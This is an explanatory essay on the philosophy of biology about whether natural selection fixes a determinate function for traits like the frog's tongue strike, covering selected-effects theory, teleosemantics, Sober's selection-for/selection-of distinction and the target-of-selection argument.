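# Indeterminacy of what a trait was selected to do

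## What does it mean to say that a trait was selected to do something?

Philosophers of biology often define the function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection favoured past traits of its type. On this selected-effects theory, the function of hearts is to pump blood, because animals have hearts today as a result of their ancestors' hearts pumping blood. A well-known difficulty is that a single history of selection often fits several descriptions of what the trait was selected to do. For instance, a frog's tongue strike was selected for catching flies, but also for getting food. Each description gives a candidate function, and if the facts about selection leave more than one candidate, the function is indeterminate. Indeterminacy is different from ignorance, because a biologist who knew every birth and death in the frog's ancestry might still face the same candidates. The difficulty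 matters most in the philosophy of mind, where one family of theories uses functions to explain how a brain state can be about something.

### Functions and accidents

A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise and adds a little weight to the chest, but biologists count only the pumping as its function. Noses warm and filter the air, and they also hold up spectacles. In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues take the nose example from Voltaire and say that a theory of function has to explain why warming the air is the nose's function and holding up spectacles is not, however well noses do it.

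Selected-effects theorists say that what a trait was selected to do depends on its history. Ancestral noses that warmed and filtered air helped their owners survive and reproduce, which is part of why noses exist now. Noses also hold up spectacles, but that doesn't explain why they exist. The biologist Konrad Lorenz explained the cat's curved claws in the same way in 1966, and the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander turned the idea into an explicit theory in the 1980s.

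The philosopher Justin Garson uses the zebra to show what is odd about this kind of explanation. Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, but deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and an effect cannot produce its own cause. The explanation makes sense because it refers to the effect of stripes on earlier zebras. Those stripes deterred flies, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, which is why there are striped zebras today.

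### Neander's definition

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, gave an influential version of the theory. Her definition applies to an item X that belongs to an organism O, such as a particular dog's heart. A function of X is to do whatever items of X's type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors and that caused natural selection to favour the genotype underlying X.

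- Neander writes "a/the" function, so one trait can have several. Feathers may keep a bird warm and also help it fly. That is not yet indeterminacy, since these are two different jobs and the bird's history may support both. Indeterminacy concerns rival descriptions of what looks like one job.
- The function is something that items of X's type *did*. The past tense matters. What this dog's heart does now plays no part in settling what its function is.
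- What those items did must have contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effects on the reproduction of relatives as well as its own.
- It must also have caused selection of the genotype. Animals inherit genes and build new hearts from them, so selection can preserve hearts only by preserving the genes for them. The word "caused" is what excludes the thumping noise, which was there all along but did nothing to spread those genes.

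A gene in fruit flies shows why the definition of function requires a contribution to fitness. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, describes the segregation distorter, which in males with one copy disables the sperm that carry the other version of the gene. As a result, it is present in 95 to 99 per cent of the male's working sperm. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed. The gene persists because it disrupts the formation of sperm, so if a function were simply the effect that explains survival, disruption would be the gene's function. Biologists do not call disruption its function, and requiring a contribution to the organism's own fitness rules it out.

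Buller also sets out the conditions for selection. The trait must be hereditary, it must have varied among organisms in the same environment, and the organisms that had it must have been fitter partly because they had it. The environment must be shared because differences in success can otherwise come from the environment rather than the trait. If one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift an identical chair that is bolted to the floor, we can't tell from this who is stronger. Some useful traits may never have had a competitor, so Buller prefers a weaker theory, which requires only that a hereditary trait contributed to ancestral fitness by having the effect in question. The choice between these theories matters little to the problem of indeterminacy, because a contribution to fitness can be described in several ways, just as an episode of selection can.

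### Malfunction

The theory is also attractive because it allows a trait to have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even though it no longer can. Garson explains that a trait's history determines which function it has, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function.

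Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses sperm to show that a trait's function need not be what the trait normally does. Nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, but fertilization is still their function because the rare successes kept sperm in existence.

Writers on the subject often call functions "normative" for this reason, though most of them intend less than the word suggests. Saying that a heart is supposed to pump means that pumping is its function and that it may fail to pump, not that anyone has an obligation.

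Recent selection counts for more than ancient selection in determining a trait's function. The forelimbs of a penguin's remote ancestors were selected for flight, but its flippers are no longer for flying. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a rival notion of function, on which a part's function is its present causal role in some capacity of the larger system. Biologists use that notion too, but it makes malfunction hard to describe, because a part that has lost the relevant capacity has also lost the causal role.

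Christie and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, about whether selected effects explain traits. They argue that the explanation works only under restrictive assumptions, and that it omits the important facts whenever the spread of a trait changes the advantage of having it. For example, about 1 per cent of male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, look like females. Selection can keep a trait that rare when its advantage depends on how common it is. Saying what the disguise does for the bird doesn't explain why so few males have it. Garson claims only that a function is part of the explanation of why a trait's frequency is above zero, which is more modest than the claim they attack. That seems defensible, though functions then explain less than the zebra example appeared to show. It also leaves the question of indeterminacy open, since even a partial explanation has to cite some effect under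 some description.

### Selection for and selection of

Everything so far assumes that selection favoured hearts because they pumped and not because they thumped. But every ancestor whose heart pumped also had a heart that thumped. In what sense did selection favour the pumping and not the thumping?

The philosopher Elliott Sober answered this question in 1984 using a toy of his young son's, in a passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with circular holes, which are large in the top disc and smaller in each disc below. Balls of several sizes start at the top. Shaking the cylinder sends the smallest balls to the bottom, the next smallest to the level above, and so on. Balls of the same size also happen to have the same colour. The smallest are black in Sober's version and red in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection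 of Distinction* (Artiga 2011).

After the shaking, the balls at the bottom are all small and all red. We can correctly say that the toy selected the small balls or that it selected the red ones, since they are the same balls. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* small balls and selection *of* red balls. But the balls got through because of their size. A small blue ball would have dropped just as far, and a large red one would have stayed at the top. So there was selection *for* smallness but not for redness. Artiga stresses that the causal fact comes first, and that asking what would have happened to other balls is a way of finding it out.

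The terms "selection for" and "selection of" also apply to organisms. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, repeats his earlier definition that there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says the weaker notion, selection of a trait, means only that individuals with the trait are fitter on average than individuals without it, and he points out that this definition does not contain the word "cause".

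The weaker notion cannot pick out functions, because traits that always occur together have the same fitness. The fitness of a trait is the average fitness of the organisms that have it. Suppose that in some early population, animals with hearts leave an average of two surviving young each, and animals without hearts leave one. Then the fitness of pumping blood is two. The fitness of making a thumping noise is also two, because the same animals do both. Counting offspring in that population therefore cannot distinguish the two traits. Buller makes the point with the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. The two properties go together, so they have the same fitness value, and warmth is the function only because it caused survival.

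Causes of this kind can be investigated in the usual way. Sober suggests imagining an animal whose heart thumps without pumping and another whose heart pumps silently, and asking how each would fare. When two genes always occur together in nature, geneticists do something similar by disabling one, then the other, then both, and comparing the results. Experiments on living animals provide only indirect evidence about their ancestors, but the question has the same form for both.

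The distinction works for hearts and coats as the selected-effects theory requires, because the heart's noise and the coat's weight accompanied success without producing it. Philosophers disagree about whether the same distinction can settle if a trait was selected for catching flies or for getting food.

### From functions to content

Beliefs, perceptions and many simpler internal states represent the world as being some way. A state's content is what it represents about the world, and this content determines what would make the state correct or mistaken. The belief that it is sunny, for example, is correct if it is sunny and mistaken otherwise. It is not obvious how a pattern of activity in nerve cells could have content. Words on a page mean something because people interpret them, but interpretation can't explain the content of people's thoughts in the same way, because each thought would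 need a further thought to interpret it.

If we say instead that a state represents whatever causes it, we can't explain how it could misrepresent anything. Suppose a small fox at dusk makes Joan believe that a cat is there. If the content of her belief includes everything that can cause it, then the content is "a cat or a small fox", and her belief is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, any case that should count as a mistake would count as a correct representation.

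Functions looked useful for explaining misrepresentation because a heart can fail to do what hearts are for, and misrepresentation might be a failure of the same sort. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that derive the content of internal states from functions. In a simple version stated by Artiga, an internal state R represents a state of affairs S if and only if the mechanism that produces R has the function of producing it when S obtains. The mechanism has that function if and only if it was selected for because it produced R when S obtained. If the mechanism produces R when S does not obtain, it has failed at its function and the animal has misrepresented its surroundings.

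The functions must not depend on anyone's thoughts, or the account would be circular. A corkscrew has its function because a designer had a purpose in mind. Selected effects appealed to philosophers who wanted to explain minds in non-mental terms because natural selection involves no such purpose.

Papineau illustrates the approach with vervet monkeys, which have one alarm call for leopards, one for eagles and one for snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up. Suppose that most eagle calls are false alarms, set off by clouds or aeroplanes. (Papineau does not claim that they are.) Selection could well favour monkeys that call readily, because looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle may be fatal. On Papineau's account, the call would still mean that there is an eagle, because looking up helped only when there was one.

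### What the strike is for, and what the signal represents

When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, the frog's visual system produces an internal signal, and its motor system responds by shooting out the tongue. Philosophers call the part that makes the signal the producer and the part that acts on it the consumer. Discussions of the frog often conflate the question of what the strike is for with the question of what the signal represents.

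A function is an effect that the strike is supposed to bring about, while a content is a condition that has to hold, there and then, for the signal to be correct. Papineau's general scheme distinguishes the two. The consumer responds to a signal R with some behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve an end E. The content of R is then the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. For the monkeys, B is looking up, E is escaping the eagle, and C is the presence of an eagle.

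The two can succeed or fail separately. A frog may strike at a real fly and miss, so the signal was correct but the strike achieved nothing. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way. Its thirst has fulfilled its function even though its belief was false.

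Papineau's scheme connects the questions because C depends on E, so any doubt about what the strike is for creates doubt about what the signal represents. But this connection is a theoretical claim, and other teleosemanticists connect the questions differently. Some give more weight to the producer and ask what the visual system has the function of detecting. Two philosophers can therefore agree that the strike is for feeding the frog and still disagree about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has misperceived anything.

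## Why does the frog's tongue strike have several candidate functions?

Frogs hunt by sight. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) reported that a frog surrounded by food will starve if none of the food moves. It will leap at anything the size of an insect or a worm that moves like one, including a dangled bit of meat. It is unclear what the strike is for because the frog strikes at things that are small and moving, but benefits because many of them are nutritious.

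### What the frog's eye responds to

Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts wanted to know what a frog's eye sends to its brain. Earlier physiologists had tested the eye with small spots of light. The four researchers suspected that the eye detects particular patterns, so they also tested it with geometrical shapes, as well as things a frog would eat and things it would flee from. Philosophers sometimes misdate their study to 1940 or 1951, the first and last page numbers of the original article.

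The experimenters placed an aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, with its hollow side facing a leopard frog's eye, and moved a magnet on the outside to slide small objects over the inner surface. An electrode recorded the activity of fibres in the optic nerve, or of the fibres' endings in the brain.

The researchers found four main kinds of fibre. Some respond to sharp edges, some to edges only while they move, and some to dimming. The fourth kind, which they called net convexity detectors, matters for the philosophical example. These fibres respond to small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. When the researchers moved a dark square slightly wider than a fibre's field of view across that field, the fibre responded well if a corner led but did not respond if a straight edge did. The fibres responded more to jerky movement than to smooth movement, and hardly at all to objects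 lighter than the background.

In one test, experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog's eye, and the convexity detectors did not respond. The detectors responded very well when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the same fibres in terms of the curvature of a dark object's edge, and they remark that the purpose of a frog's vision is to help it get food and evade predators. These descriptions are compatible as summaries of the experiments, and conflict only when someone asks which of them gives the function of the mechanism.

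The frog in the philosophical literature is simpler than the real one. Philosophers usually suppose that a single signal links the sight of a small dark moving thing to the strike. But the recordings came from frogs that were lying still, so they do not show on their own that convexity detectors trigger the strike. Later experiments on toads examined that connection more directly. Many philosophers also suppose that frogs eat only flies. Artiga adopts that assumption to keep the example simple but points out that it is false.

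### Three descriptions of one strike

The function of the frog's tongue strike might be to catch small dark moving things, to catch flies or to get food. Ancestral strikes did all three, and frogs whose strikes did so left more offspring. To see how these functions differ, suppose a frog strikes three times and swallows a fly, then an edible beetle, then an airgun pellet.

| Candidate function | Fly | Beetle | Pellet |
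|---|---|---|---|
| Catching small dark moving things | success | success | success |
| Catching flies | success | failure | failure |
| Getting food | success | success | failure |

If the strike is for catching small dark moving things, the strike at the pellet succeeded. If it is for catching flies, it failed because the pellet was not a fly, and if it is for getting food, it failed because the pellet was not edible. Since the strike failed under both of these last two candidates, we need the beetle case to distinguish them.

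The same disagreement arises over the signal that triggers the strike. If the signal represents that something small, dark and moving is there, the frog was right about the pellet but unlucky. If it represents that a fly or some food is there, the frog misperceived the pellet. We can't determine whether the frog made a mistake using a theory that allows all of these contents, yet philosophers brought functions into the theory of content mainly to explain mistakes.

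The candidates also have an order, as Neander pointed out. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman 2021) describes this order for the frog, which tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. Neander calls candidates low if they are close to the features that trigger the response, and high if they are close to the features that made the response beneficial.

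There are more than three candidate functions. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, describes a range of them using an imaginary creature, Democritus, that grabs and eats any orange round thing near it. Most orange round things in its surroundings are peaches. Candidates lower than "orange round thing" include a shadow on the creature's retina and activity in a group of its nerve cells. Candidates higher than "peach" include nutritious peaches, nutritious peaches without poison, and nutritious peaches without poison that are far from any predator. The highest candidate is whatever is good for Democritus.

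All of these can qualify because the usual notion of indication is weak. On Martínez's definition, a signal indicates peaches if it is more likely to occur when a peach is nearby than in general, and this is not due to chance. Democritus's signal meets that condition for peaches, for food and for orange round things.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Examples like the frog contain several problems that philosophers have often discussed under one name.

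One problem arises when two properties always occur together. In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor supposed that all the flies in the frog's surroundings are small dark moving things, and vice versa. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would then have been equally adaptive, so we could describe the function either way. But if the content of the frog's signal depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained content in terms of natural facts about the frog.

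*Darwin and Disjunction* (Shapiro 1992) quotes Fodor's conclusion that "huffing and puffing and piling on the teleology" would not help. Shapiro replies that the difficulty depends on Fodor's assumption that a state must be causally related to what it is about. Fodor later turned the argument against the theory of natural selection.

The heart's pumping and thumping always occurred together too, but only the pumping caused success. In the frog's case, the fly's size, darkness and movement caused the frog to strike, and its nutrients caused the frog to benefit from striking. Both contributed to the frog's success, because a frog benefits only if it notices the prey and the prey feeds it.

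A related problem arises even without properties that always occur together, because a trait usually helps an animal through a series of effects, each bringing about the next. The encyclopedia gives an example that Neander published in 1995. In a population of antelopes, selection favours an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new form increases the antelopes' oxygen uptake, which lets them move to higher ground, where they find richer pasture in summer. Because they eat better, they resist disease, escape predators and attract mates more successfully, so they are more likely to survive and reproduce.

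All of these effects contributed to the haemoglobin's spread, so on the selected-effects theory it seems to have been selected for all of them. Unlike the two jobs of a feather, these effects are stages of one job, and the choice between them matters when the earlier stages occur without the later ones. For example, a descendant of these antelopes might live in a lowland zoo, where its haemoglobin takes up oxygen as well as ever but the animal never climbs to better pasture. Its haemoglobin is performing its function if that function is taking up oxygen, but not if it is giving access to high pasture, even though the animal's blood is healthy.

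The frog's strike contributes to survival in the same way. The frog's visual system responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which gave it nutrients, which helped it survive and breed. This would be true even if many small dark moving things were inedible and much of the available food was large and pale. The encyclopedia therefore treats this as a more serious problem than Fodor's, which seems right because Fodor's argument depends on a coincidence that seldom occurs in real environments.

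In 1986, the philosopher Fred Dretske raised a further problem, about the causes of a signal. His example was a group of marine bacteria that do best without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. The field lines are inclined, and as Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) explains, swimming along them takes the bacteria towards the mud, where there is little oxygen. But a bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria upwards to their deaths.

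Dretske was looking for a case in which a natural system makes a mistake, and this looks like one. If the function of the magnetosomes is to indicate where there is little oxygen, or the direction of the earth's field, then they misled the bacteria. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, whatever produces it, they worked correctly, because the bar magnet changed the local field. Selection could not have favoured indicating the mud without also favouring indicating the local field, since the bacteria had no other way of finding the mud.

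The problem would remain even if the bacteria could also find the mud by detecting a drop in light. We could still say that their internal state had the function of indicating either magnetic north or reduced light, and both are nearer causes than the lack of oxygen.

Dretske's problem concerns the causes of a signal, whereas the antelope's concerns the effects of a trait. Both problems arise for the frog. Light reflected from a fly forms an image on the frog's retina, and the resulting signal carries information about the fly, the light and the image. It would be odd to say that the frog represents its own retina. People certainly represent more than patterns of light. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object, since otherwise they would not try to sit on it.

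Dretske's solution was to restrict determinate content to creatures that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If there is no limit to the cues such a creature could learn to use, its state cannot have the function of indicating a fixed list of nearer causes instead of the distant one. Philosophers dispute whether this works. The proposal also seems to imply that innate perceptual systems cannot misrepresent anything, which is a serious problem, and Dretske later seems to have dropped the restriction as a general requirement.

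### A worked example

We cannot use the success of past strikes to decide between low and high candidates, as some invented numbers show. Suppose ancestral frogs made 1,000 strikes at small dark moving things. Of these, 700 hit flies, 200 hit other edible insects and 100 hit inedible specks. Each edible insect, whether a fly or not, added 10 units to the frog's fitness, and each speck subtracted 1 unit through wasted effort.

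The total gain was 900 × 10 − 100 × 1 = 8,900 units, or 8.9 units per strike. We can sort the same strikes by any of the three descriptions of their targets.

| Description of the target | Share of strikes it fits | Mean gain when it fits | Mean gain when it does not | Mean gain over all strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | 100% | 8.9 | no such strikes | 8.9 |
| Food | 90% | 10 | −1 | 8.9 |
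| Fly | 70% | 10 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

The last column is the sum of the mean gains, each weighted by its share of strikes. For "food" this gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9. For "fly" it gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6.33, which is also 8.9. The 6.33 is the mean gain from the 300 strikes that did not hit flies, of which 200 gained 10 units and 100 lost 1.

The total must be the same in every row because the descriptions only sort the same strikes into different groups. A strike at a speck counts as a correct response if the target is supposed to be a small dark moving thing and as a false alarm if it is supposed to be food, but the frog loses 1 unit either way. Martínez derives the same result for Democritus, whose mechanism contributes the same amount to fitness whether we describe it as an indicator of peaches or of orange round things. His calculation also includes the occasions when the mechanism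 does not respond, which the frog example leaves out.

The middle columns differ, and they show the trade-off between low and high candidates. As Bergman puts Martínez's point, low candidates maximise the probability that the signal is right, given that it has occurred. In the example, "small dark moving thing" is right every time, while "food" is right nine times in ten. High candidates maximise the value of being right. A strike gains an average of 10 units when there is food, but 8.9 when there is a small dark moving thing.

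Selection depended on the overall gain, which combines how often each kind of target turned up with how much it was worth. That figure gives no reason to prioritize being right often over being right when the gain is large, or the reverse. Multiplying the two quantities and choosing the candidate with the highest product would favor "food" over "small dark moving thing" by 9.0 to 8.9, but only because the multiplication leaves out what the frogs lost by striking at specks.

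"Fly" fits fewer strikes than "food", and the frog gains no more on average from the strikes it fits, so these measures give no reason to think that the strike is for catching flies. Candidates higher than "food" can have a higher average gain. If predators were near some of the edible insects, so that striking at those insects gained the frog less than average, then "food with no predator nearby" would fit fewer strikes than "food" but have a higher average gain. Martínez doubts that there is a clear place to stop moving to higher candidates.

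Now suppose that all 1,000 targets were flies, each worth 10 units. This is Fodor's case. "Small dark moving thing", "fly" and "food" each fit every strike, with a mean gain of 10. The candidates therefore tie whether we prefer the one that fits most often or the one with the highest mean gain when it fits. In the mixed population we need a reason to prefer one of these measures, but here choosing a measure would not single out a candidate.

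### What the history does settle

The facts of selection still exclude many descriptions. Pellets would trigger the strike as reliably as flies do, but catching pellets is not one of its functions. As Bergman says, even if ancestral frogs had sometimes struck at pellets, those strikes would not have contributed to the mechanism's success. In the worked example, the 100 strikes at inedible specks lost an average of 1 unit each, which could only have made the mechanism less likely to spread.

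Other conditions contributed to the frogs' success but are poor candidates for what the signal represents. A frog needed oxygen to benefit from any strike, for example, but oxygen was present whether or not the frog's brain produced the signal, and wherever the signal placed the target. Bergman's version of teleosemantics counts only conditions that vary from one signal to another, such as the presence of an insect at a particular place.

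Contrived descriptions are more troublesome. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) imagines that the strike is for catching insects before some future date and pellets after it, when a researcher will reward the frog with food for each pellet. Every successful strike so far fits this description, since the date has not arrived. Bergman replies that new cases must resemble the old ones in some natural respect, and he admits that he does not explain the distinction between natural and contrived resemblances. Relying on it seems fair, because the same puzzle affects any attempt to generalise from past cases, and biologists need the distinction as much as philosophers do. But the distinction does not settle whether the strike is for catching flies or catching food, since both are natural ways of classifying what frogs eat.

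Better evidence about the diet of ancestral frogs would not resolve the remaining ambiguity, which is about whether a function should match what the mechanism responds to or what made responding worthwhile. Such evidence could show biologists whether the frogs lived mostly on flies or mostly on beetles, which would change the number 700 in the worked example.

Bergman illustrates this by stipulating the whole history of an idealised frog. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision and casts an image on its retina. The frog's nervous system produces a signal that corresponds to the speck's position and velocity, and this signal makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue. The tongue hits the speck, and the frog swallows it. The speck is an insect, and digesting it makes the frog more likely to survive and breed. We know every step, and we know that past frogs succeeded by going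 through all of them. Yet "there is a speck flitting by" and "there is an insect flitting by" both describe conditions that held whenever the mechanism succeeded in this way. More records of meals, births and deaths would only add instances of the same sequence, so anyone who wants a single answer needs a principle for choosing among facts already known.

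## Can the answer be found by asking what would have been selected otherwise?

Philosophers most often choose between the candidates by asking what selection would have favoured if the properties of the frog's prey had not occurred together. If small dark moving things had not been flies, a detector for them would not have spread. If flies had looked different, frogs would have evolved a detector that responded to that look instead. So the target of selection seems to have been flies, and responding to small dark moving things was how frogs found them. Philosophers call this test the target of selection argument, and according to Artiga almost all teleosemanticists have relied on it. They disagree about what the frog's target was.

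### How the test works

The test compares two properties at a time.

1. Choose two properties that went together in the animal's past, either of which could explain why the mechanism was useful. For the frog, these might be the property of being small, dark and moving, and the property of being a fly.
2. Suppose that the small dark moving things had been pellets instead of flies. Frogs with the actual detector would have swallowed pellets, and the detector would not have spread.
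3. Suppose that flies had looked like red triangles, which is Artiga's example. Frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles.
4. Compare the results. Frogs would have tracked flies whatever flies looked like, but they would not have tracked small dark moving things whatever those things were. The connection with flies is more robust, so flies were the target.

The suppositions need limits, since almost anything might have happened if flies had been different. Philosophers usually consider the nearest possible world, the one that departs from actual history only as far as the supposition requires. If we suppose that flies were red and triangular, for example, we can't also suppose that frogs could smell well enough to find them in the dark.

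The test's popularity is easy to understand. In Fodor's case, the candidates always occur together, so counting past successes cannot distinguish them. The test can, because it doesn't need actual cases in which one property occurred without the other. It also resembles the reasoning that excludes the heart's thumping, and its result does not seem to depend on which description a biologist finds useful.

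### Different answers from the same test

In 1990, the philosopher Kim Sterelny concluded from the test that the frog's signal represents a fly. Millikan and Shapiro used the same reasoning to argue that it represents food. They point out that if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved a detector for whatever was food and would have ignored flies. Carolyn Price, another teleosemanticist, argues that the signal represents something like "nutritious fly". She explicitly rejects the test, but Artiga thinks she relies on it when she explains how abstract a content should be.

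If a frog snaps at a fly with no nutrients in it, the frog's signal is correct on Sterelny's answer but not on Price's.

Philosophers disagree because the test's result depends on which candidates they compare. The test favors "fly" over "small dark moving thing", but "food" over "fly". It includes no rule for when to stop comparing, so each philosopher has to find a reason outside the test for stopping at a particular candidate.

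Shapiro offers such a reason in reply to Fodor. He argues that a state counts as the solution to a problem of selection only under particular descriptions. Generalisations in foraging theory, the part of evolutionary biology that studies how animals find and choose food, depend on using those descriptions. This is a good reason to prefer "food" to "small dark moving thing", since a theory of feeding has to specify which things feed an animal. It is a weaker reason to prefer "food" to more demanding candidates, such as "food worth the effort of catching". Foraging theorists also care about how much energy an animal spends catching its prey, so that description would suit their generalisations at least as well.

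### The polar bear's coat

In 1995 the philosophers Goode and Griffiths argued that the test leads to an absurd conclusion if we keep applying it. If flies had not enhanced frogs' fitness, selection would not have favoured catching them, and frogs would have evolved to catch things that did enhance fitness. The same is true of food in general, and of the particular proteins that make a fly nourishing. By this test, the frog's signal therefore represents the presence of a fitness-enhancing thing, rather than a fly, food or those proteins.

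Their main example is the polar bear's coat. The test correctly implies that there was selection for warmth and not for weight, since selection would still have favoured a warm, light coat but not a cold, heavy one. But it also implies that there was selection for enhancing fitness and not for warmth, since a warm coat that did not enhance fitness would not have spread, whereas a fitness-enhancing coat that was not warm would have.

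Artiga observes that the problem is wider than Goode and Griffiths mention, because the same counterfactuals hold for anything that natural selection has produced. Every signal in every animal would represent a fitness-enhancing thing, and hearts, coats and eyes would all have the same function. The theory would also misdescribe malfunction, since a heart that pumped perfectly inside a sterile animal with no relatives to help would be failing at its only function.

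Goode and Griffiths argue that the test goes wrong when it compares descriptions at different levels of explanation. Warmth and weight are rival explanations of why the coat spread, so the test works for them. Warmth and fitness are not rivals, because the coat enhanced the bear's fitness by keeping it warm. The description in terms of fitness is more general and supplements the one in terms of warmth.

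Artiga explains the point with a variation on Sober's toy, in which a light sensor lets through only balls that reflect red light. There is selection for redness in this toy, and also for colour as opposed to size. But a ball that was coloured but not red would have stayed at the top, while a red one would have dropped. Applied to these two properties, the test would imply that there was selection for redness and not for colour, although there was selection for both.

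The test favours the more specific property in the toy and the more general one in the coat. So the error Goode and Griffiths identified is that the test forces a choice between two correct descriptions, not merely that it favours general ones. They conclude that several of the frog's candidate functions are correct, each suited to a different branch of biology.

### Whether the candidates are levels

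The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* calls colour a determinable and red one of its determinates, meaning that being red is a specific way of being coloured. The labels are relative, since red is itself a determinable with scarlet as a determinate. Artiga takes Goode and Griffiths to mean that the coat's warmth either is a determinate of its fitness or realises it, as some activity in the nerves might realise a functional property such as pain.

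In all such cases, anything with the specific property must also have the general one. Nothing could be red without being coloured, so we cannot imagine a ball that is red but not coloured, as the test requires. Artiga thinks the test cannot be used on red and coloured because this half of the comparison is missing.

He then points out that the disputed candidates are not like this. A coat could be warm without enhancing fitness, for example in a hot climate, or enhance fitness without being warm, perhaps by hiding the bear from its prey. A fly need not be food, and food need not be small, dark or moving. Both halves of the comparison make sense for these pairs, so a difference of level does not stop us from applying the test to them.

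This reply works if "level" means what Artiga takes it to mean, but Goode and Griffiths could adopt a weaker meaning. The shape of a piece of metal makes it a key, but only if there is a lock that it fits. Warmth might realise fitness in the same sense in the Arctic cold, though not everywhere. Artiga concedes that fitness is an awkward example for his argument, since philosophers disagree about what kind of property it is.

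His reply also does not cover some pairs of candidates. Bergman notes that the properties in a high and a low candidate may merely tend to occur together, because of some causal connection, or one may necessitate the other. "Fly" and "food" only tend to occur together. But being a nutritious fly necessitates being a fly. We cannot imagine nutritious flies that are not flies, so we cannot fully carry out the test between Sterelny's answer and Price's. The same problem arises whenever someone adds a condition to a candidate, as in "fly that is not poisonous".

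### What has to stay the same

Artiga does not want to defend the test. His own objection is that people who apply it to the frog are no longer asking Sober's question.

When we ask whether polar bears have thick coats because of the warmth or the weight, we imagine removing one of these properties and keeping everything else the same, including the Arctic environment and the way selection works. If there would still have been thick coats, the property we removed did not contribute to the result. We can apply the same test to the frog by keeping its actual detector and changing only the prey.

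| Trait | Property removed | Would the same trait still have spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear's thick coat | Weight | Yes |
| Polar bear's thick coat | Warmth | No |
| Frog's detector | The buzz of the prey | Yes |
| Frog's detector | The small, dark, moving appearance of the prey | No |
| Frog's detector | The nutrients in the prey | No |

Flies buzz, but frogs hunt by sight, so silent flies would have fed them just as well. The test therefore correctly excludes "catching buzzing things" as a function of the strike, and it would do so even if every fly and nothing else had buzzed. This is an advantage over counting successful strikes, which could not have excluded it.

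The last two rows have the same answer. Frogs with the actual detector would have starved if small dark moving things had contained no nutrients. They would also have starved if flies had looked like red triangles, because the frogs would never have struck at the flies. Being nutritious and being small, dark and moving both helped to cause the detector's success, and the test gives no reason to prefer either property.

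To conclude that flies were the target, we have to let the frog change as well as the fly, so that frogs facing red triangular flies can evolve a detector for red triangles. But this changes the question from what caused the actual detector to spread to which detector would have evolved in its place. The new question is a legitimate one about evolution, but the distinction between selection for and selection of was not meant to answer it.

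The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the problem remains even if the prey's appearance and its nutritional value are not always found together. In the worked example, 100 of the 1,000 strikes hit specks that looked like prey but were inedible. Those strikes showed that specks were not worth catching, but not whether the strike is for catching things with a certain look or for getting food. It is hard to see how imaginary strikes at specks could settle that question.

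In the later paper *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga still holds that Sober's distinction cannot solve the problem, and uses dragonflies as the example. Dragonflies have a set of neurons that fire only when a target of a certain size moves in a certain direction. The dragonfly then quickly changes course, and it catches its prey 95 per cent of the time. If we assume that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, then the mosquitoes' small size, their nutrients and their lack of poison all help to explain why selection favoured these neurons, so asking which of these properties were causes does not rule any of them out.

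### Justifying the test without Sober

A defender of the test could accept all this, drop the appeal to Sober, and suggest that the function of the frog's detector is determined by what frogs would have tracked if they had been free to evolve differently. Artiga argues that this makes the function depend on irrelevant facts.

His example concerns the proteins that make flies nutritious for frogs, which he calls proteins X. Was the detector selected for finding flies or proteins X? The test is to consider what would have happened if flies had lacked those proteins. Frogs might have switched to other animals that contained them. But those animals might have been poisonous, or too fast or too big to catch, and a new hunting mechanism might have been very hard to evolve. Frogs would then probably have kept catching flies and adapted to digest whatever proteins flies did contain. By this test,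 the detector was selected for finding proteins X if switching prey would have been easy, and for finding flies if it would have been hard.

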